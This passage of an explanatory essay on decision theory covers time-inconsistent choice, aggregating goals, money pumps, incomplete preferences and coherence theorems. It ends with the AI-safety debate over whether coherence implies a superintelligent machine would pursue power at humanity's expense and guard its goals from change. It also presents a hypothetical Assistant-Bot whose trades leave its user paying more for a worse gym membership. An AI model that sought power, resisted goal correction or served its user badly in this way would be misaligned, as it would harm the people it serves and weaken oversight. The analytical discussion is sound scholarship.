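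Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this must happen when people who enjoy income in the same way but discount it differently choose by a weighted sum of their scores. Jackson and Yariv are thinking of couples, committees and companies, and also of a single person with several motives.

They also tested human planners, and reported the results again in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Each planner chose payments for other participants, who had been assigned different discount factors. Coloured tokens stood for payments at different dates, and each participant's discount factor determined how much cash they got for a token of each colour. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Nobody had to wait for the money, so the planners' own impatience can't easily explain these results.

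The farmer might try to cure herself by using the average factor, 0.7, for everything. She would then never reverse a plan, but she could undercut herself in a worse way. Suppose she can choose between these two streams of income over three days:

| Income | Security (0.9) | Comfort (0.5) | Her score (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 542 | 350 | 438 |
| 248, 60, 300 | 545 | 353 | 437 |

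With the averaged factor she chooses the steady income, although the uneven one is better for both security and comfort. The uneven income pays less on the middle day and more on the first and last. Comfort benefits most from the extra early money and security from the extra late money, but the averaged factor doesn't give either gain enough weight to make up for the smaller middle payment.

Jackson and Yariv use an example like this, with discount factors of 0 and 1, to explain their main theorem, which also appears in the published article, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015). The theorem is that a rule for combining goals can't be time-consistent if it never goes against a ranking that all the goals share and gives weight to goals with different discount factors. Jackson and Yariv use a stronger definition of time consistency than Millner and Heal do, requiring the ranking of two streams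 to stay the same when both start later. An agent can fail this requirement and still keep to every plan it makes, so the theorem doesn't force an agent like the farmer to either break her plans or ignore one of her goals.

The farmer can do so by carrying her weights forward. After one day she gives security a weight of 0.9 and comfort a weight of 0.5, rather than equal weights, and after t days the weights are 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. On day one, taking 10 at once scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 14, and waiting another day for 13.5 scores 0.9 × 12.15 + 0.5 × 6.75 = 14.31. These are the same totals she worked out the day before, so she waits as planned.

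Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that some memory of this kind is necessary. He requires a combined preference that satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory, treats options as equal when they are equally good for every goal, and ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow. If the goals' discount factors may differ, no weights that ignore the past can meet all these conditions. Weights that shrink in proportion to each goal's discount factor can meet them, and the agent needs to remember only one extra number per goal.

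### When a reversal costs something

A change of plan does not always leave an agent worse off. When the farmer takes the 10 she had planned to pass up, her comfort score is 10 instead of 6.75, and her security score is 10 instead of 12.15. She has favoured comfort over security, which is allowed.

She does undercut herself if she pays for the plan. Suppose the early payment will arrive unless she changes the order, and each change costs 0.1. Today she pays to switch to the later payment, because switching raises her total by 0.31 and the fee lowers it by only 0.2. Tomorrow she pays to switch back. She ends up with the 10 she would have had anyway, minus two fees, which leaves her worse off in both security and comfort.

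Pitis has an example in which the agent pays no fees. Every day a woman can either work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two goals gives these values on the first day:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

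The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same four values, so she plays again and puts off work for another day. She ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Whether she has undercut herself depends on how we describe her goals. If they are simply work and play, she hasn't, because no other plan contains more play. But each of her selves gives endless play a value of 1 and endless work a value of 3, so every self would rather she had worked. The selves' verdict seems better here, because a bare list of her goals leaves out how she weighs them, just as the ferry captain's list left out that safety came first.

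Carrying the weights forward solves her problem. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so she works. The ratio of work's value to play's keeps growing after that.

The drawback of this remedy is that her first self decides for all the later ones. After ten days the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of what it was, and it keeps falling. If she comes to think in middle age that she should play more, the weights won't adjust. Pitis does not think later selves should have to follow the first one indefinitely, and points out that they needn't. By her first self's standards, playing for one day and working for the next thirty is already better than endless work, whatever she does afterwards. She could therefore reset the weights every thirty days or so, or let the influence of her old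 weights fade gradually. Both methods avoid endless play while allowing small departures from earlier plans.

### Goals that come with different beliefs

Weights may also have to shift when goals come with different beliefs, as they can when one agent acts for several people. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but one is 90% sure it will be red and the other is 90% sure it will be green. They disagree even though each knows what the other thinks.

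If the robot splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. By the owners' own lights, splitting is therefore worse for both of them. Yet no robot that gives their interests fixed weights can match the bet. With weights r and 1 − r, it always gives the first owner everything if r is above 2/3, always gives the second everything if r is below 1/3, and always splits the cake in between. (Ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 don't help.)

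The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot sees. If both weights start at 0.5, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.45 and 0.05, and the first owner gets everything. Critch and Russell prove that every policy undominated for the owners works this way for some choice of starting weights. The rule resembles the one for mixed discount rates, except that the weights change with the accuracy of each owner's predictions instead of each goal's discount factor.

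An agent with a single set of credences has no reason to make the bet. If the robot has credence p that the cake is red, it expects the bet to bring the owners 30p and 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so they can't both reach the 20 that each owner gets from an even split. When the owners share the same beliefs, Critch and Russell's rule doesn't change the weights. An agent acting for a committee may therefore need to shift its priorities to avoid undercutting the committee, but such a shift in a single person with one view of the world needs some other explanation. The bet also has to remain binding after the cake is seen, because the owner who guessed wrong will then want to split it.

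### Can a series of choices be irrational?

The film-goer with foresight ended up with the first film, although all her selves would have preferred the fourth. Pitis calls his procrastinator's similar behaviour "plainly irrational". Brian Hedden gives a reason to disagree in his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), where he argues that we can judge the rationality of a decision but not of a series of actions.

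Hedden starts from the "ought" that is supposed to guide us. What you ought to do in this sense depends on your beliefs and desires, as it did for Lois and her fish, and your options must depend on them too. An option must also be something you can do and believe you can do. Hedden concludes that your only options at any moment are the decisions you can make then.

On this view, seeing the fourth film is not an option in week 1, because it depends on what she decides in weeks 2 and 3. She can only decide whether to go tonight. Since she correctly expects to go next week if she waits, she is comparing 3 with 2.5, and she chooses well. At no point could she choose the whole series, so she can't be criticised for it. Hedden uses this reasoning to reject money pump arguments. He is also sympathetic to the broader view that every requirement of rationality applies to a person at a particular moment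 and depends only on her state of mind at that moment.

One difficulty for the broader view is that reasoning takes time. Suppose someone comparing two job offers gives commuting a lot of weight when she considers the first but forgets about it when she considers the second. Her attitudes may fit together at each moment, but she has reasoned badly. Hedden allows decisions to be "near-instantaneous". But if a few minutes of thought can belong to one reasoner, he needs to explain why four Saturdays can't.

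His account also depends on how far a person can bind herself to a plan. In week 1 she can decide, in Hedden's sense, to wait until week 4, and this would be her best decision if she kept to it. It fails only because she expects to abandon it in week 3, which a resolute chooser would not do. So whether she ends up with the mediocre film depends partly on her strength of will, and her selves in different weeks are less separate than four strangers sharing a coupon would be.

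Even if Hedden is right about rationality, his view doesn't settle whether a person is coherent. She can decide well every Saturday and still end up with less than she could have had by the standards of each of her selves. Her later selves were free to wait but didn't want to, just as Nadia was free to turn down the digging. We can say that she undercut herself without claiming that any of her decisions was irrational.

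The two views come closer to agreeing when she can pay to commit herself to the fourth film. Suppose the cinema offers in week 1 to exchange her coupon for a ticket to that film, for a fee she values at 1. She can accept on the spot, and the exchange is worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 to her, against 3 for tonight's film, so by Hedden's standard too she would be wrong to refuse. The agent without foresight would refuse because she expects to wait for the fourth film anyway, and her only mistake in week 1 would be in predicting what she will do.

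## Must an agent that never undercuts itself maximise one utility function?

At any one time the film-goer can score every film and choose by that score. Ruth was coherent even though she has no single score for her money, her free morning, good bread and a chat with her friend. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent like her never wastes anything it wants, a single utility function can still describe all its choices, whether or not the agent has ever thought of one.

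The main example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives he saves and has a budget of $100 million. Suppose Robert funds a treatment that costs $800,000 for each life saved and turns down another that costs $300,000. If he can expand or shrink both, he should move $2.4 million from the first to the second, which would lose 3 lives and save 8. Once no such move is left, nothing he funds costs more per life than anything he turns down, and we can name a price in between. That price may not be unique. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer between them, his spending fits any price between those two. A dollar matters to Robert only because of the lives it could save elsewhere.

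A single price per life can fail when treatments can only be bought in large units. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert has $4 million left and two remaining options, one that saves 15 lives for $5 million and one that saves 8 lives for $4 million. The first costs less per life, about $333,000 against $500,000, but he can't afford it, so he rightly buys the second. No single price fits both passing up the first and buying the second unless we add that he only considers what he can afford.

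### Weights and the shape of the choices

Now suppose Robert cares about both children and older patients, but has no settled idea of how to trade one against the other. He can choose from three programmes, each of which would use his whole budget.

| Programme | Children saved | Older patients saved |
|---|---|---|
| Children's ward | 10 | 0 |
| Shared clinic | 7 | 7 |
| Geriatric ward | 0 | 10 |

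He can also split the budget, and half the money has half the effect. Dividing it equally between the children's ward and the clinic, for example, saves 8.5 children and 3.5 older patients on average. If we plot every result he can reach, with children saved along the bottom and older patients saved up the side, the points fill a *convex* region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

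When the region is convex, every undominated result maximises some weighted sum of the goals. With equal weights, the clinic scores highest, with 14 against 10 for each ward. If a child counts as much as three older patients, the children's ward scores highest, with 30 against the clinic's 28. An equal split between the children's ward and the clinic maximises the weighted sum only if a child counts as much as 7/3 older patients, because the two then tie.

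To see why such weights always exist, take any undominated result x. The points that beat x on both goals lie above it and to its right, and they form a convex region of their own. Robert can reach none of them, so this region doesn't overlap with the region of results he can reach. We can always draw a straight line between two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line has to pass through x, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region above and to the right of x. We can therefore write it as

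w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c

where neither weight is negative. Every result Robert can reach lies on this line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than x. With more than two goals, a flat surface takes the place of the line.

(One of the weights may be zero. A Robert who gave older patients no weight would see no difference between saving 10 children and saving the same 10 along with 2 older patients. So maximising a weighted sum guarantees an undominated result in the Pareto sense only if every weight is positive.)

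Now suppose that the clinic is badly run and saves only 4 children and 4 older patients, and that Robert can't split the budget. The clinic is still undominated, because each ward saves nobody in one of the two groups. But no choice of weights gives it the highest score. It scores 4w₁ + 4w₂, while the wards score 10w₁ and 10w₂. The average of the wards' scores is 5w₁ + 5w₂, so at least one ward always scores higher than the clinic. Robert can choose the clinic without undercutting himself, even though he isn't maximising any weighted sum of his goals.

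Choosing at random can restore the result. If Robert tosses a coin to choose between the wards, he saves 5 children and 5 older patients on average, which beats the clinic on both goals. Lotteries fill in the missing points, so the region of average outcomes is always convex. An agent that judges lotteries by their averages on each goal, and never picks a lottery that another beats on every goal, must therefore maximise a weighted sum of those averages. But however the coin lands, Robert will save 10 people in one group and none in the other, and he may not think either outcome is better than saving 4 of each.

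If Robert chooses the clinic, he could still be maximising a utility function. He might score each result by the smaller of its two numbers, so that the clinic scores 4, each ward scores 0, and the coin toss scores 0 on average. For any single choice, some utility function ranks the chosen option first. Yudkowsky's claim is interesting only if one function has to fit many choices.

There is a good argument that it must. Say that Robert runs two hospitals. At the first, saving one more child would mean losing one older patient, and at the second, it would mean losing two. If he saved one more child at the first hospital and one fewer at the second, he would save the same number of children and one more older patient. If he can make small adjustments like this, he wastes lives unless he trades off children against older patients at the same rate in both hospitals. An administrator who ran only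 one hospital could use either rate without wasting lives.

### States in place of goals

Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility is the mathematician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. We can show most of the argument on the same graph if each axis now measures how well a plan does in one state of the world instead of how well it serves one goal. The ferry captain, for example, has two states to consider and now has a third plan.

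| Plan | If the night is calm | If there is a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Sail | 10 | 0 |
| Wait until morning | 6 | 6 |
| Sail, then turn back halfway | 7 | 2 |

Neither sailing nor waiting dominates turning back, since waiting is worse on a calm night and sailing is worse in a storm. But if the captain tossed a coin between sailing and waiting, he would average 8 on a calm night and 3 in a storm, which is better than turning back in both cases. No credence justifies turning back either, because it beats waiting only if his credence in a calm night is above 0.8 and beats sailing only if that credence is below 0.4.

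Adding lotteries makes the region convex, as before, so every undominated plan maximises a weighted sum of its results in the different states. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, we can treat them as credences and the sum as an expected utility. The theorem also covers rules for acting on new information. Given suitable conditions, such as a finite number of states, a rule either fits some starting credences updated by conditionalization or is dominated by a rule that does.

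The theorem assumes a table with one number in each cell, and that a coin toss between two of those numbers is worth their average. The captain therefore needs a utility function before the theorem can apply to him, and the theorem then provides only his credences.

If he cares about safety and punctuality but has no exchange rate between them, each cell holds two numbers. The same reasoning gives him a weight for each goal in each state, but these weights needn't come from one set of credences and one exchange rate. He might act as if a storm were likely when he thinks about safety and unlikely when he thinks about punctuality. Critch and Russell's robot did something similar for its two owners, who disagreed about the colour of the cake.

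### What the theorems leave unproved

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem cited in this debate proves the general claim. As *Let's look for coherence theorems* explains his standard, such a theorem would have to show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies only by maximising expected utility. The well-known results show something else:

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
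|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and continuity | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts satisfy similar conditions, with no probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility for some credences |
| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets at its credences | It is open to a sure loss if the credences are inconsistent |
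| Complete class theorem | Every result in every state has a utility | Undominated rules maximise expected utility for some credences |

The first two theorems don't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they don't limit what an agent wants. Every theorem that the table links to preferences or utilities assumes completeness, so none of these results can show that an agent with a preferential gap undercuts itself. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not what mathematicians would call proofs.

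*Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample to one precise version of the claim. In a game, a positive whole number is hidden. You can refuse to play and get nothing, or you can pick a number. You lose if you pick the hidden number and win otherwise. Refusing is undominated, because any number you pick might be the hidden one. But nobody who maximises expected utility would refuse. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, picking a number is better than refusing if your credence that it is the hidden one is less than about one in a million. There must be such a number, because your credences in infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1.

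A commenter on the essay objects that someone who turns down every good bet merely because she might lose is doing something wrong, so dominance must be too lenient a test. The author replies that calling a bet "good" already assumes there are odds to judge it by, which the theorem was supposed to prove. That is a fair answer, but the counterexample matters little in practice because it needs infinitely many numbers. With only a billion, refusing would maximise expected utility for a player who considered them equally likely and minded losing more than a billion times as much as she valued winning. The essay reports that the claim does hold for single-turn games, by the complete class theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

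### Trading down by way of Oslo

Gaps in preference are a more serious difficulty because they seem so ordinary. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives everyday reasons why a comparison may stay unresolved, such as obscure options or too little time to work out the answer, though it also mentions the common defence that people do make choices in the end.

Ines has a contract for a job in Lisbon at £50,000 a year. She has no preference between that job and one in Oslo, and £1,000 more or less in Lisbon wouldn't change this. In March she may swap her contract for the Oslo job. If she does, in April she may swap Oslo for the same Lisbon job at £49,000. Her preferences permit both swaps, but if she makes both, she loses £1,000 a year and gains nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a case with this structure, and Johan Gustafsson uses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational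 preferences have no gaps.

Ines's preferences allow her swaps but don't require them, unlike the pizza diner's. Thornley therefore proposes a policy that would protect her, which is never to choose an option she considers strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Ines gave up Lisbon at £50,000, so she wouldn't take it at £49,000 and would stay with Oslo. She could also have kept her first contract.

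This policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. She gives up the first contract only if something she can still get, such as Oslo, is no worse. In April, the policy could make her act against her preferences only by ruling out an option she preferred to Oslo. But it rules out only options that are worse than the first contract. If one of these were better than Oslo, then by transitivity the first contract would be too, and she wouldn't have swapped.

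Sami Petersen formalises this idea for decision trees of any size. His agent follows only plans that pass a test comparing them with the other available plans, and he proves that no other sequence of actions would predictably have left it better off by its own preferences. So an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated policies, even if no single utility function represents those preferences.

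Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies here too. By April the £50,000 contract is out of reach, so on his view it shouldn't matter that Ines once turned it down. She has no preference between the two remaining jobs, so she may take either, and two permissible choices can then lead to a sure loss. But coherence of action doesn't require her to ignore what she turned down in March. Remembering it is a sensible way to choose, and easier than what the resolute diner had to do, because she doesn't have to act against a present preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they can't repair the argument against an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

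The policy depends on knowing what is coming. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines someone who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and refuses them all on principle until she ends up alone. If she would rather have married one of them than stay single, the policy has made her worse off. She should have accepted the first suitor if she could have foreseen this. Otherwise she was unlucky, but she would be foolish to keep following the policy now. An agent that faces surprises needs a more flexible version, which compares whole policies by what the agent knew when it chose them.

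Some people protect themselves more simply, by keeping what they have unless they prefer the alternative. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) lists the economist Michael Mandler's 2005 work among the defences of incomplete preferences, and reports that Mandler has also used them to explain this habit. Mandler distinguishes *psychological preference*, which may be incomplete, from *revealed preference*, which is inferred from an agent's choices.

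If Ines had this habit, she would keep Lisbon at £49,000 if offered Oslo, and keep Oslo if offered Lisbon at £50,000. Yet she would swap Lisbon at £49,000 for Lisbon at £50,000. If each of these choices revealed a preference, her preferences would go in a circle. But no series of swaps could leave her worse off, because she makes a swap only when she prefers what she gets.

### A committee of drives

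AI alignment researcher John Wentworth generalised from examples like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019), modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function. The committee trades only when no member objects. It may never take a loss, even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw this conclusion. Wentworth changed his mind after conversations, reconstructed in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, that convinced him the members can gain by bargaining with one another. For example, John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping.

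| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could agree to drop his veto if the other did too.

To see what they gain, imagine 100 evenings. On some, they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the rest they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

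| Evenings starting with mushroom, anchovy | Agreement | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | Both keep their vetoes | 200 | 150 |
| 50, 50 | Both drop their vetoes | 250 | 200 |
| 20, 80 | Both keep their vetoes | 260 | 120 |
| 20, 80 | Both drop their vetoes | 220 | 260 |
| 20, 80 | John drops his, David drops his on a random quarter of evenings | 280 | 140 |

When the two kinds of evening are equally common, dropping both vetoes helps both men. When there are 80 anchovy evenings, David would refuse that deal because he would lose too much anchovy. A randomised deal solves this problem because, on average, the committee gains anchovy on 20 evenings and gives it up on 20 others. The total anchovy stays the same, while 20 mushroom pizzas are replaced by 20 pepperoni pizzas.

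Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal of this kind exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either and a third. If no three options are related this way, the options fall into levels. The agent prefers any option on a higher level to any option on a lower one and has no preference between options on the same level, so a utility function can number the levels. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They add that if the members of a market could gain in this way, someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts.

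They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David are far-sighted when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find a deal that suits both. The value of a pizza they hope to trade away can also change as the remaining offers run out, so they may need to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking of toppings.

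In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". He has a point. If John and David knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow the offer of anchovy, they could accept both offers without a contract, since they would end up with a pizza they both prefer. A far-sighted agent with incomplete preferences could also adopt the randomised deal as a policy, because the deal does better on average by both of the agent's utility functions.

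But the bargaining argument still shows that someone who watched the committee all year could describe it as one agent with one utility function. The randomised deal maximises a weighted sum in which David counts twice as much as John. With those weights, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7 and mushroom scores 4, so swapping mushroom for anchovy is an improvement and swapping anchovy for pepperoni makes no difference. The weights depend on the deal, though, and another deal might have given the two men different weights.

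A person's drives can also gain by bargaining with each other. In an example from an online discussion, the drives are two ferrets that control one man's body. One wants to eat bagels and the other wants to argue on the internet. If they fight for control, the second may make him drop a box of 100 bagels to spend five minutes online, and the first may make him sell his phone for $10 to buy three bagels. Both would do better by cooperating, and the example suggests that they would then behave like a single agent that maximises something like the smaller of two scores, one for bagels and one for time online.

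That is a single function but not a weighted sum, and it is the same rule that ranked the badly run clinic above both wards. Suppose the ferrets can have 4 bagels and 4 hours online, or toss a coin for 10 bagels or 10 hours. Each ferret gets 5 on average from the toss, so both prefer it. A single agent whose utility is the smaller number gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so it takes the 4 and 4. The ferrets have good reason to stop fighting, but this doesn't settle which kind of single agent they should become.

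### A coin toss that is better than either of its results

In the ferret case, as in Robert's, the coin toss is better on average than an alternative that neither outcome of the toss clearly beats. Lederman generalises this into an argument about incomplete preferences. His consumer prefers more apples and more oranges, but has no preference between keeping her present fruit and trading 2 oranges for 4 apples, or between keeping it and trading 2 apples for 4 oranges. If a fair coin decides which trade she makes, she gains one apple and one orange on average. Should she prefer the toss to keeping what she has?

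Lederman finds it very plausible that she shouldn't, because she will take home one of the two results and she prefers neither to what she has now. He calls the general principle *Negative Dominance*: you prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. But Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if the consumer values each fruit evenly, so that an equal chance of gaining or losing 4 of the same fruit makes no difference to her. The proof has four steps:

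- Take a draw with four equally likely results: gain 4 apples, lose 4 apples, gain 4 oranges, lose 4 oranges. By independence, it is exactly as good as no draw.
- Add 4 oranges to the result in which she loses 4 apples, and 4 apples to the result in which she loses 4 oranges. The draw is now better than no draw.
- Two of the results now bring 4 oranges, one with no change in apples and one with a loss of 4. Since only the apples differ, she can replace both results with their average, which is 4 oranges for 2 apples. In the same way, the other two results become 4 apples for 2 oranges.
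- What remains is the coin toss between the two trades, so she should prefer it to keeping her fruit.

An agent with gaps like hers must therefore give up independence or Negative Dominance, or deny that anyone could value each fruit so evenly. Lederman shows that the last option doesn't help much, because weaker assumptions lead to the same conflict. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance but weakens independence. Dubra and colleagues use sets of utility functions, which keep independence and therefore violate Negative Dominance.

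Repetition counts against Negative Dominance, as it did against the employee's yearly coin toss. If the consumer accepts her toss 100 times, she has an over 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges than she started with, so if she refuses every time, she will almost certainly have fewer of both than if she had accepted. The argument is again weaker for a single toss.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance in *Share the Sugar* to argue that there are no gaps. They are concerned with how good outcomes are, not what a particular agent prefers. They suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, so neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, and that an extra $1,000 wouldn't make either life better than the other. A coin toss then decides how two people will live.

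| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |

Each person has an even chance of either life in both lotteries, but lottery 2 adds $1,000 to the artist's life, so it is better for each person and seems better overall. However, lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, these outcomes should be incomparable too, and by Negative Dominance lottery 2 can't be better. The contradiction disappears if the two lives are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from single lives to groups of people, so that it also applies to trade-offs such as total welfare against equality.

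This argument resembles Hare's case of the two boxes but relies on a weaker principle, Negative Dominance. Someone who defends taking the regular box compares the boxes separately for heads and for tails. Negative Dominance applies only when no possible result of one lottery is better than any possible result of the other, so it does not apply to Hare's case. For the same reason, it is compatible with stochastic dominance, unlike the rule of comparing the boxes separately for each side of the coin.

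Some egalitarians would resist the step from "better for each" to "better overall", because they care about equality between the lives people end up with. Tarsney and colleagues find the step attractive, but they admit that neither it nor Negative Dominance is beyond dispute. For anyone who wants to keep incomparable lives, they think the most natural move is to give up Negative Dominance, though this also means giving up the view that either of Hare's boxes is permissible.

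Accepting that requirement seems reasonable for an agent that wants to avoid undercutting itself, and the agent can do so without filling the gaps in its preferences. Lederman's consumer can judge lotteries by their averages on each goal, accept the repeated tosses, and still have no preference between her present fruit and either trade. Since lotteries make the region of average results convex, any undominated policy she adopts will then fit some exchange rate between apples and oranges. She needn't have had that rate in mind, and with the same preferences she could have adopted a policy that fits a different rate.

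## Can any behaviour be called coherent if the goals are chosen to fit it?

Lederman's consumer can adopt an undominated policy first, and others can find an exchange rate that fits it afterwards. But if we can also choose an agent's goals afterwards, we can call anything it does coherent. Alice lost 3 apples in her three trades and gained nothing. Suppose we add a goal that scores 1 if she makes exactly those three trades and 0 otherwise. Every other course of action scores lower on this goal, so none dominates hers, and she counts as coherent.

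The same trick works for any agent. We take everything it did and give it a goal that ranks this history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that this works for any history of behaviour we might observe. The usual example is a robot that twitches on the floor. Grace explains that it might want to make the right twitch in each exact situation, want the whole course of the universe that happens to include its twitches, or be indifferent between all outcomes. Fitting goals to behaviour is even easier if we may also make up beliefs. We could explain why Ben wasted £3 on the bus to the market by supposing that he expected the driver to let him ride for free.

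Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to the argument that a superintelligent machine would be rational, would therefore maximise expected utility, and so would pursue power and resources at our expense. Shah answers that the twitching robot also maximises a utility function, yet it doesn't pursue power or resources. In the discussion under Grace's essay, he explains that he doesn't object to the coherence arguments if we assume from the start that the agent cares about things, and about fairly simple things. He denies only that they can establish that an intelligent agent must care about anything.

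### Preferences at one moment and conduct over time

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly sides with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He points out that the standard axioms of expected utility concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. The outcomes exclude one another, so the agent gets only one of them, and most of its preferences concern choices it never faces. But when we call an agent coherent, we are usually judging what it did over time. The axioms don't cover this, so Ngo tries two ways of extending them.

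One way is to give a fixed score to each *state*, a snapshot of the whole world at one instant. An agent is then coherent if, for some such scores, it always took the action with the best prospects, counting the scores of all the states still to come. The other way is to score whole histories. Ngo applies both to a traveller who, like the taxi passenger, goes round three cities and ends up where he started, at $50 a ride. If his goals are about states, and he could have stayed where he was, he has wasted $150. If they are about histories, he may simply have wanted a round trip. (Grace jokes that an airline could claim to have money-pumped anyone who flies to Paris and back.)

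Scoring histories excuses everyone, so Ngo looks harder at scoring states, and finds three problems:

- No theorem requires an agent to keep the same scores over time. Ngo doesn't press this one, because a very capable machine would have good reason to protect its goals from change.
- Some reasonable goals aren't about states. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false.
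- The traveller never gets back to the state he left. He is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and he remembers the trip. Each of his choices was between states that he had never faced before, so scores for states can excuse him too.

In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same one a second later, we call her preferences inconsistent, although strictly speaking the two situations differ because she remembers the first offer. But no theorem determines which differences to ignore. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the overall argument.

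### An excuse has to be true

Grace replies that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it has, not on preferences that would make its behaviour coherent. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has real preferences that don't favour this exact series of twitches. An observer can still invent a goal that favours them, but that doesn't satisfy Alex's own preferences. Alex therefore has a reason to change, and if it can change itself, its behaviour will change too.

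Her more lifelike example is a program, Assistant-Bot, that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades you to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than you had for $5. If Assistant-Bot likes talking to the gym's sales program, nothing may have gone wrong. But if it wants you to have money and a good membership, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has undercut both goals, however well some other goal would fit its purchases.

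Grace's reply agrees with the definition of coherence, which concerns what an agent wants, not what somebody could imagine it wanting. The difficulty is finding out what it wants. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat. The other couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we can expect the second couple to drive off once they resolve their conflict.

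Ngo objected that Grace never explains what an agent's inner preferences are. In a footnote she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo thinks this again defines preferences by behaviour. He compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a sound system of health points would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but said that designing a machine is more like designing a liver.

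Deciding whether an agent has undercut itself seems closer to Kokotajlo's case. We can find fault with the gym deal without a full account of how Assistant-Bot works. We need to know only that it wants you to have more money and more use of the gym, because the deal is worse however Assistant-Bot weighs the two.

Grace adds that coherence could change what behaviour we should expect even if it rules nothing out. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it makes its preferences coherent, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding dolphins. This is her guess about how agents reform themselves, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Shah agrees that the argument makes sense for agents that already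 have goals to some degree, but he doesn't know how strong the effect is.

### A robot that stays where it is

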